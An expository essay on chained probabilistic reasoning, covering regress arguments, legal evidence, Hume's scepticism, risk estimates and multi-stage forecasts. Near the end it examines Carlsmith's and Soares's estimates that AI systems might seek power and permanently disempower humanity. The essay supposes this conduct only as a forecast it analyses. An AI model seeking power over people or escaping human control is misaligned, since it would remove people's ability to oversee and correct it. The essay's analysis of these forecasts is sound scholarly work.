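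In most chains the links differ in strength. The influence of a distant claim is then the product of all the differences α − β between it and the conclusion. If this product tends to zero as the chain gets longer, the chain alone determines the conclusion's probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call these chains the "usual class". In exceptional chains, α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 so quickly that some influence always remains. In one of their examples, the differences are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, and their product tends to 1/2. However far back such a chain goes, the conclusion's probability still depends on a claim further back, so the chain alone doesn't determine it. The same is true of an endless chain in which every reason entails the next claim. Lewis's demand for a starting point is therefore reasonable for deductive chains, though not for the probable ones he was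 writing about.

James Van Cleve defended Lewis by objecting that nobody could complete an infinite calculation, and that there would be no probability until it was complete. But the terms form a series with a known sum, so there is no need to add them one at a time. Dennis Dieks also defended Lewis, suggesting that he may have been thinking only of chains in which the second term is negligible. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find it strange that Lewis never said so in two decades of debate. They add that a claim may have other support, which still counts if the stated reason is false.

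### A definite probability and a justified belief

Reichenbach was right about the arithmetic, but an endless chain can fix a probability for a claim without justifying belief in it, partly because the probability may be low. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, each claim is ten times as likely when the reason for it is true as when it is false, but the conclusion has a probability of only 0.09. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that their condition for support, which is only that α is greater than β, is far from sufficient for justification.

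William Alston raised a more general objection to explaining justification by conditional probability. Suppose someone believes Susie plans to leave her husband because he believes she told her friend Joy so. Even if Susie's telling Joy would be strong evidence, his belief is poorly supported if he has no good reason to think she did. Alston thought standard probability theory leaves this out. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that the theory includes the probability of the reason in both terms of the formula.

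This answers Alston's complaint about the theory, but the worry remains for endless chains, where the result depends entirely on the values of α and β. In the bacterium example, these values come from experiments. Someone who invented an endless series of reasons and gave each link the values 0.9 and 0.2 would get a probability of 2/3 for any conclusion she liked. She needs grounds for the links, and Lewis could say that such grounds are the foundation he was asking for. But the grounds don't have to be certain, so this reply would not save his claim that probability requires certainty.

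The values also need to be fairly precise. If the clerk's 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and his 0.2 anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the final probability could be anything from 0.40 to 0.86.

### How people handle uncertain steps

In a common two-step chain, we infer a fact from a report and then a hypothesis from that fact. Applying the chain formula to the likelihood ratio shows that even slight doubt about the report can remove most of the value of strong evidence.

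Suppose the probability that a suspect's coat has a rare dye on it is 0.99 if he is guilty and 0.001 if he is innocent, so the dye has a likelihood ratio of 990. But investigators rely on a technician who reports the dye 95 percent of the time when it is there and 5 percent of the time when it is not. The probability that he reports dye is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941 if the suspect is guilty, and 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.051 if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio of the report is only about 18, because almost all reports of dye on innocent people's coats are mistakes. Weak evidence loses much less of its strength. If the probabilities of dye on the coat were 0.6 and 0.3, relying on the same technician would reduce the ratio only from 2 to 1.84.

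People seem to find this hard to see. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two shortcuts they might take. One is to treat the report "as if" it were perfectly reliable, which would give a ratio of 990 in the dye example. The other is the "best guess" strategy, the subject of *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). Someone using it settles on the most likely answer at the first step, pays little attention to the alternatives, and may then reduce her estimate somewhat because the source is unreliable. Reducing 990 by 5 percent gives about 940, which is still more than fifty times too high.

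Johnson tested 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters for the US Army. He gave them problems that each had two hypotheses and reports from sources whose reliability they knew. The men said which hypothesis was more likely and at what odds. Their odds were mostly too cautious by the standard of Bayes' rule. But as the sources became less reliable, the men did not lower their odds enough, and with the least reliable sources their odds were generally too high. The men's descriptions and Johnson's analysis both suggested that they were using reliability as a multiplying weight, as in the 5 percent reduction above.

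This was a small group doing an artificial task, since people are seldom told exactly how reliable a source is, but the results fit earlier experiments. Schum, DuCharme and DePitts showed people data too briefly for them to be sure what they had seen. People overestimated the force of this data, and did so more when it would have been stronger evidence had they been sure of it. Johnson's soldiers were also generally cautious, which probably concealed how little they discounted the better sources.

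### Inferences from inferences in court

Chains of this kind are normal in trials. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* gives the example of a not fully credible witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. The court has to judge whether the defendant was there before it can judge what his presence shows. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, was the first to point out that most reasoning about evidence has several stages.

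Lawyers have sometimes appealed to a rule that a court may not rest one inference on another. Tillers (2010), in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"*, calls this prohibition "largely-nonexistent" and says that it would be practically impossible to infer anything without drawing inferences from other inferences. Some courts allow such chains, but only if the first inference is established as a fact or is the most plausible one available.

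Wigmore also rejected the prohibition. He praised a 1938 Arizona decision, *New York Life Insurance Co. v. McNeely*, for allowing inferences from inferences while respecting the distrust of long chains. Tillers, who revised Wigmore's treatise, warns against reading too much into this praise. Wigmore thought that individually weak inferences could add up to a strong case. He set no minimum strength for any single inference and instead considered whether all the evidence together met the standard of proof.

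In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. J. Cohen held that the law requires the first conclusion in a chain to be beyond reasonable doubt before anything else can rest on it. He also defended this requirement on logical grounds. Tillers replies that most legal authorities don't expressly state any such requirement.

The chain formula shows why someone might want Cohen's requirement, and why it is too strict as a general rule. Suppose a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. It gives the first claim a probability of 0.6, and the second a probability of 0.6 if the first is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the court treats the first claim as established, it will accept the second, even though the second claim's probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. Requiring near certainty about the first claim would prevent this mistake. But if the second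 claim's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the result would be 0.62, and the same requirement would make the court reject a sound conclusion.

Edmund Morgan, another scholar of evidence, proposed discounting a conclusion by multiplying the probabilities along the chain. Tillers rejects this method, partly because it ignores how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. He also doubts that real evidence often comes in separate chains with fixed strengths. In one of his examples, a court must decide whether a supermarket floor was wet when a customer fell. The court first hears that the air was warm, which it takes as a sign of a wet floor. The customer then shows that ten other people fell at the same spot within ten days, each time with water on the floor. This is strong evidence, but those falls also happened on warm days. The court may now suspect that careless staff, rather than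 warm weather, caused the wet floors it had associated with warmth, and so give the warmth less weight.

The second line of evidence has changed the strength of a link in the first, so the court can't assess each line separately and then combine the results. Tillers concludes that the image of a chain is at best a provisional aid, and that a court should also ask how well all the evidence fits together.

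## Doubt about whether the reasoning itself is sound

A court can judge every witness fairly and still combine the evidence wrongly, and the historian can know exactly how reliable the mill's ledger is and still convert its dates incorrectly. People know from experience that they make such mistakes, so they should be somewhat less confident in a conclusion than their premises alone would allow. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that anyone who applied this correction consistently would end up believing nothing.

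### Hume's regress

The argument has five steps:

1. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Someone who has just finished a proof should therefore consider how often he has gone wrong before, and this makes his conclusion only probable.
2. Judgements of probability need the same correction, because people make mistakes in those too.
3. The correction is itself a judgement that could be mistaken, so it needs another correction, and so on without end.
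4. Each correction is only probable, so it weakens the original belief a little more, even if it is favourable.
5. Nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, so in the end no belief is left.

Hume supports the first step with the example of a merchant's accounts. Nobody thinks a clerk is infallible when adding a long column of figures. But a long sum consists of many short ones, and there is no length at which a sum stops being certain and becomes merely probable.

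Hume thought no one loses all belief in this way. He said that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that after one or two corrections the thinking becomes so strained that further doubts have little influence. Because the argument persuaded no one, even though he could find no error in it, he concluded that belief has more to do with feeling than with reasoning.

Later philosophers thought less of the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But these critics disagree about which step is wrong.

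### Does every correction lower a credence?

In his 1785 essay on reasoning, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid replied to Hume that using reason to prove that reason has no force is like claiming to see clearly that everyone is blind. Hume had anticipated this reply. He says that the sceptic uses reason's authority to attack reason, so the argument and its target weaken together. Showing that a sceptic relies on reason does not show which of his steps is mistaken.

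In *Of Reasoning*, Reid also held that every proof gives its conclusion the same full strength, though some proofs are easier to follow. On this view, human fallibility does not weaken a proof. But a person who has written forty lines of algebra still has to ask whether those lines are a proof, and his record of mistakes is relevant to that question.

The fourth step is more doubtful than the first. Doubt about an estimate lowers it only if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.9 in the result of a long calculation because he gets nine in ten such calculations right. He then realizes he may have misjudged his record, and thinks his true rate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. His credence should be the average, which is still 0.9. If he instead thought his true rate was equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, his credence should fall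 to 0.85, but he would need a reason to think so, such as a habit of forgetting his mistakes.

The fifth step is mathematically wrong. If successive corrections reduce a credence by 10 percent, 1 percent, 0.1 percent and so on, a credence that starts at 1 never falls below 0.89. And if a credence did fall to zero, the mathematician would have to be certain that his result was wrong, whereas Hume says the argument leads to a suspension of judgement.

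Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that the usual reading of Hume's argument rests on the same mistake Lewis made about endless chains. This reading ignores the chance that the result is right even though the judgement supporting it is wrong, as when the mathematician makes two errors that cancel out. If we include these cases, the credence normally settles above zero, as it does in endless chains, and only the influence of remote doubts disappears.

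Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, objects to the third step and denies that reason obliges anyone to keep correcting corrections. The example of the mathematician supports him, because once the mathematician has used everything he knows about his own mistakes, further reflection gives him nothing new to use. In Oxford lectures from 2024–25, Millican points out that the argument disappears from Hume's later work and suggests that Hume had realised it fails.

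The fourth step fits badly with Hume's own observation in the *Treatise* that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. Going over a proof again is different from merely remembering that one is fallible, because the check could have revealed a mistake and didn't.

### Why checking is not just another source of error

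Checking a proof is nevertheless another fallible step. Roush (2013) turns this into a paradox in *Justification and the Growth of Error*. If every fallible step adds to the possible error, then the things people do to become more reliable, such as checking a proof, asking an expert, filling a gap in an argument and collecting more evidence, must all make them less reliable.

In one of her examples, a painting changes hands fifteen times on its way to an auction, and each transfer has a 99 percent chance of preserving the genuine work. The probability that all fifteen do so is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. A buyer about to spend millions therefore brings her own expert. If the expert is also 99 percent reliable and counts as a sixteenth step, the probability falls to 0.85, which would mean the buyer was better off without him.

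Roush answers that the product gives the probability of a *conjunction*, the probability that all the claims are true together. The buyer wants to know only how probable it is that the painting is genuine, and she uses her judgement of the expert to reach a judgement of the painting. Roush calls this step *composition*.

For composition, Roush uses the same rule that gave the historian her credence of 0.865. Suppose a driver is 80 percent sure that her mechanic is right about batteries 90 percent of the time, and he says she needs a new one. If the 90 percent figure is wrong and she has no idea how reliable he is, Roush gives his claim an even chance. Her credence that she needs a new battery is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, whereas multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives only 0.72. If she knows that his reliability is between 0.85 and 0.95 even if it isn't exactly 0.9, her credence is between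 0.89 and 0.91.

These figures also count against Reid's maxim that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence than the chain's weakest link. The driver's credence in her weakest judgement is 0.8, and her credence in the conclusion is higher. Reid's maxim may still hold for a chain of strict deductions whose conclusion has no other support.

Roush's calculation suits a driver who knows nothing about her battery except what the mechanic tells her. If she had already tested the battery and had a credence of 0.95 that it was dead, a fairly reliable mechanic's agreement should not lower her credence to 0.82. She has to combine his report with what she already knew, as Bayes' rule does.

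Filling a gap in an argument helps for a simpler reason, which Roush calls *replacement*. Suppose someone jumps from A to D with a 0.9 chance of being right, then works out the smaller steps from A to B, B to C and C to D. If she has a 0.99 chance of getting each of these right, the chance that all three are right is about 0.97. The longer argument is safer because the small steps replace the risky jump. It is worse for some people, such as the experts Roush mentions who are good at large steps and become bored or confused by small ones.

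Adding a claim to the end of a chain leaves the earlier claims in place. If a claim has a probability of 0.88 and the next has a probability of 0.95 given that the first is true, the next can keep a probability of 0.88 only if its probability would be about 0.37 were the first false. Roush concludes that the lines of a long argument need some plausibility of their own. This explains how confidence can last through many steps, but not how much of that confidence the argument justifies. The tenth copy of the ledger was also fairly likely to contain the word "paid", but it was almost no evidence about the original.

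### A proof that passes a check

Suppose a mathematician thinks a new proof has a 0.8 probability of being correct and gives it to a colleague to check. The colleague passes 95 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 such proofs, 800 would be correct and 200 faulty. She would pass 760 of the correct ones and 20 of the faulty ones. If she passes this proof, the mathematician's credence that it is correct should rise to 760/780, or about 0.97.

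Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds before the check are 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so the odds afterwards are 38 to 1. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.95, as if the check were another step in the argument, gives 0.76, which is the probability, before the check, that the proof is correct and will pass.

If the colleague rejects the proof, the mathematician's credence falls to 40/220, or about 0.18. Before he hears from her, he should expect his credence to become 0.97 with probability 0.78 and 0.18 with probability 0.22. The weighted average is 0.8, his starting credence. The same is true of any check whose reliability he has judged correctly, so a check can lower his confidence, but he can't expect it to do so on average. If he knew beforehand that further thought was bound to lower his credence, as Hume's fourth step implies, he should have lowered it already.

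A second colleague with the same success rates would raise the odds to 361 to 1, or a credence of 0.997, if her mistakes were independent of the first colleague's. If she overlooked exactly the same errors, her approval would add nothing. If their mistakes partly overlapped, so that she passed 95 percent of the correct proofs that reached her but also half of the faulty ones that fooled the first colleague, her approval would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and would raise the credence to about 0.986. Roush recommends checking inferences in reverse order and asking other people to check them, because repeating a procedure tends to repeat its mistakes.

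Roush also requires that checking a correct step twice be no more likely to produce an objection than checking it once. This is stricter than necessary. The colleague in the example wrongly rejects one correct proof in twenty, but her approval is still good evidence because she passes correct proofs much more often than faulty ones. The mathematician does need grounds for these rates beyond the colleague's own word.

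### Very small probabilities

In most everyday cases, a small chance of a mistake in the reasoning makes little difference. It makes a great difference when an argument concludes that something is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific reports that give tiny probabilities for catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates P(X | A), but its readers need P(X), which follows from the rule that Roush uses:

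P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be just one in a thousand if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Nearly all of the total therefore comes from the possibility of a flaw, and it is about a thousand times the report's figure.

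One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's reasoning is flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Many of those errors were harmless slips in rounding or copying, and neither figure directly measures how often a risk report reaches the wrong conclusion.

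A flaw can be in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics of the bomb, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory of heat that did not include radioactivity.

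Physicists assessed whether a particle accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit, so the flaw did not mean that the danger was greater.

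Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest number in the formula to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the report's example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total probability of catastrophe from one in a million to about two in a billion. They argue that people who rely on a very small figure for the total need some reason to think that this probability is small too, though they do not claim to know the true risk from any collider.

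If a report gives a moderate probability, a flaw in its reasoning could just as easily mean that it overstated the risk as that it understated it. But a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. No argument can remove the possibility that it is itself flawed, but a second argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used three arguments against the danger of black holes, and the later ones were designed to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

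Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes this figure in a discussion of how courts should handle dangerous experiments, and objects that the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. A judge who cannot check the physics can still ask how often arguments of that kind are wrong.

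The formula also applies to the argument for using it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and his co-authors are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, rather than the corrected estimate of one in a million. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001, or about one in ten million. Hume described this kind of doubt about a doubt. Here it reduces the effect of the correction by a factor of ten, which moves the estimate only part of the way back to one in a billion.

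### How long proofs can earn near-certainty

If each step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof with 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Yet mathematicians are almost certain of theorems with much longer proofs. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, suggest that this is because a proof is a network rather than a chain. One claim often supports many later ones, and several routes can lead to the same result.

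Suppose every step has a 1 percent chance of error. A single line of 20 steps has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. With two separate lines of 10 steps, either of which is enough to establish the conclusion, one mistake can't break the argument. Each line has about a 9.6 percent chance of containing an error, and if their errors are independent, the chance that both do is only 0.9 percent.

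Viteri and DeDeo add that support can run backwards, from a conclusion to the claims it rests on. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 hardly makes anyone surer of the sum, but it shows that the axioms lead to the right answer. They call this backward support *abductive*. In their model, each claim is either believed or disbelieved at any moment, and is more likely to be believed if the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it are believed. A computer updates the claims repeatedly, and the degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time it is believed. Physicists use the same mathematics to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up.

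In the model, average belief jumps to near-certainty as the error rate per step falls below roughly 10 percent. Viteri and DeDeo call this jump an *epistemic phase transition*. It depends on enough separate routes between claims, so it can't happen in a simple chain, where belief fades with distance.

To see whether real proofs have the right structure, they analysed 48 theorems that mathematicians had proved with Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. They also mapped four texts by hand: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics*, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The table shows some of the results when each step has a 1 percent chance of error.

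| Text or proof | Claims in the network | Degree of belief in the final theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | above 0.999 |
| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 0.989 |
| Algorithm for the greatest common divisor (Coq) | 10,792 | 0.932 |
| Euclid's geometry (original text) | 475 | above 0.999 |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 0.906 |
| Wiles's proof | 142 | 0.941 |

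For most of the Coq proofs, belief in the theorem ends up above 0.99, the reliability of a single step. A chain of 12,407 steps with that reliability would almost certainly contain a mistake. Viteri and DeDeo explain that the figure for Wiles's proof is low because he was writing for specialists and did not mention common lemmas every time he used them, so his network lacks many connections that the proof really has. The low figure therefore does not mean that his proof is less secure than Euclid's.

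These results assume that the influences of a claim's neighbours add up and that every link of the same type is equally reliable. In the main simulations, backward support is as strong as forward support. If it becomes much stronger, belief in the theorem can fall, because the outcome then depends on how plausible the conclusion seemed at the start. The results also assume that the reader begins with a credence of 0.75 in each claim. Disbelief can spread through the network as easily as belief, so a reader who starts out hostile could become just as certain that the theorem is false. If the mild initial trust in thousands of claims all comes from trusting one author, it is much weaker evidence than thousands of separate judgements would be.

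Viteri and DeDeo say their model describes how people come to believe proofs, not whether they are right to. A proof with a serious error could have many plausible consequences and convince its readers in the same way. Testing whether faulty proofs usually have a different structure would require a comparable collection of them, which Viteri and DeDeo did not have. The model explains why mathematicians don't lose confidence with every line, but the case that this confidence is justified rests more on separate routes to the same result and on checks that would probably have exposed a mistake.

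## Multiplying probabilities in a multi-step forecast

Some events can happen only if every stage in a sequence succeeds, whereas a theorem may still be provable another way if one proof contains a mistake. A new medicine, for example, reaches patients only if it works in the laboratory, is safe, succeeds in trials and wins approval. A forecaster can estimate the probability of passing each stage and multiply these probabilities. Forecasters disagree about whether this improves their estimates.

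For stages A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all earlier stages).

This rule is exact no matter how the stages depend on each other, provided the forecaster estimates the probability of each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The product equals the probability of the outcome if the outcome needs every stage and nothing more. If there are other ways to reach the outcome, the product is only a minimum, as it was for the argument with ten premises.

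Small errors at each stage have a large effect on the final probability when they are all in the same direction. Six stages at 0.9 give 53 percent, and six stages at 0.8 give 26 percent, so a forecaster who estimates every stage 0.1 too low roughly halves the result. Six stages at 0.5 give less than 2 percent.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, lists the six stages he thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

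Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes three mistakes. People estimate the probabilities of later stages without really supposing that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look improbable. Someone who already doubts the outcome will be tempted to lengthen the list.

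Yudkowsky thinks the first mistake was probably Silver's. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the remaining two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied a 74 percent chance. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won several times.

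Suppose a candidate has a 0.2 chance of being a strong campaigner and a 0.8 chance of being a weak one. A strong campaigner passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.4. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next.

| Stage | Chance of passing, judged before the race | Chance of passing, given that he passed all earlier stages |
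|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Multiplying the chances in the first column gives 1.6 percent, whereas multiplying those in the second gives the right answer, 11 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 72 percent chance of passing the last two, although the chance of passing each one seemed to be 50 percent at the start.

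The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, because bettors in March 2016 knew the polls, the delegate counts and the state of Trump's rivals, as well as that he had passed four stages. Someone in 2015 who assumed only that Trump would pass those four stages might have given him less than a 74 percent chance.

Yudkowsky doubts that overlooking other routes was critical to Silver's forecast. Arbital does count the forecast as an example of this oversight, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth.

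Silver has explained his error differently. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports Silver as saying that his percentages were "subjective odds" and not the output of a statistical model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and there was too little data to build one. Silver also suggested that he should have started from a probability of 10 to 12 percent. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objected that such a revision only looks rigorous, and doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on polls alone since January, and they had clearly pointed to Trump.

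Ten years after the race, Silver called the forecast "the biggest mistake of my career" in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*. He blamed his belief that populist candidates always fade and his trust in research finding that party elites usually get their way. Both would have misled him just as much if he had estimated Trump's chances in a single step. His forecast therefore illustrates the fallacy well, but it is weak evidence that splitting the question into stages caused his error.

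Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate the chance of success in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied, in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that all his probabilities were already conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier. A reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that this is hard to do about thirty times in a row. If the early stages went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would change nearly all the later estimates.

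### Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe from AI

The best-known estimate of this kind in the debate about AI is by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

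In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the estimate and made a quick estimate of his own using the same six stages. The table shows both sets of figures.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
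| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

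Carlsmith's probabilities for the six stages multiply to about 5 percent, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the stages. Soares's probabilities multiply to about 69 percent.

Carlsmith anticipated much of the criticism. He warned that people may find it hard to update on the earlier stages when estimating later ones, that extra stages tend to push the result down, and that the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. He therefore added a three-stage version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. But he noted that a short list can hide how many things have to happen.

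Soares still worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent came mostly from the method. People who try to look reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability near one half, so n stages give about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three stages and 1.5 percent for six. Carlsmith's figure lies between these. Soares found signs of the same bias in himself, because his quick estimates came to 77 percent with three stages and 69 percent with six.

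The three-stage version does not settle whether Soares was right. Carlsmith's answer stayed the same when he halved the number of stages, whereas it should have risen eightfold if the number of stages had determined it. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, and says he was used to thinking in terms of the six stages, so their agreement is not an independent check.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument as a list of ways things could turn out well. Soares replied that this doesn't fix the problem, because any one item on the list is enough for survival. He suggested instead listing things that all have to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives only a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

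In his replies alongside the criticism, Carlsmith says that survival does not strictly require all three conditions. If survival were certain with all three in place and had a 0.3 chance otherwise, its probability would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 percent rather than 22.5 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of conditions for survival can therefore give too low a figure, as multiplying the probabilities of stages towards catastrophe can, because the outcome may occur without all of them.

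Carlsmith also argues that some claims really are conjunctions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks a forecast should have as many stages as there are separate things that must happen, and should make any shared cause a premise of its own. In Silver's case, the shared cause might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests a sudden rise in the systems' abilities, or generally incompetent responses by societies. But he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful systems arrive. He also doubts that scenarios outside his six premises make up more than half of the risk.

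Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from disagreement about AI. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth stages alone account for a factor of more than five. At the third stage, Carlsmith thinks training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, whereas Soares expects the technical problem to be very hard. At the fifth, Carlsmith expects people to learn from smaller disasters. Soares thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and he cites the response to the coronavirus pandemic to argue that governments would waste any warning they got. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling and said he was considering revising his fifth figure, because worlds with that much damage might be more likely to end with humans losing all power than he had assumed.

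Soares has since stated his view even more strongly. In 2025, he and Yudkowsky published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Evidence that people overrate conjunctions

The multiple-stage fallacy makes an outcome look too improbable, but experiments in which people judge a combination of events as a whole have mostly found that they overestimate its probability.

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their probability of success is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, against 0.50 for the single draw. They also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in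 seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, although the seven draws then have the higher probability, 0.52. A common explanation is that people start from the chance of red on each draw, 0.9 or 0.1, and adjust it too little.

Professional forecasters make a similar mistake with real events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 percent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave 0.47 percent that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that American-Soviet relations would be completely suspended. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it happens only if the first does. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made the story easier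 to believe.

These results do not contradict Yudkowsky. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the chance of each draw but misjudged the chance of all seven together, an error that multiplying would have corrected. Silver combined his six figures correctly, but the figures themselves were wrong. A forecaster who judges a detailed story as a whole is therefore likely to overestimate its probability, while one who guesses at each stage separately may underestimate it.

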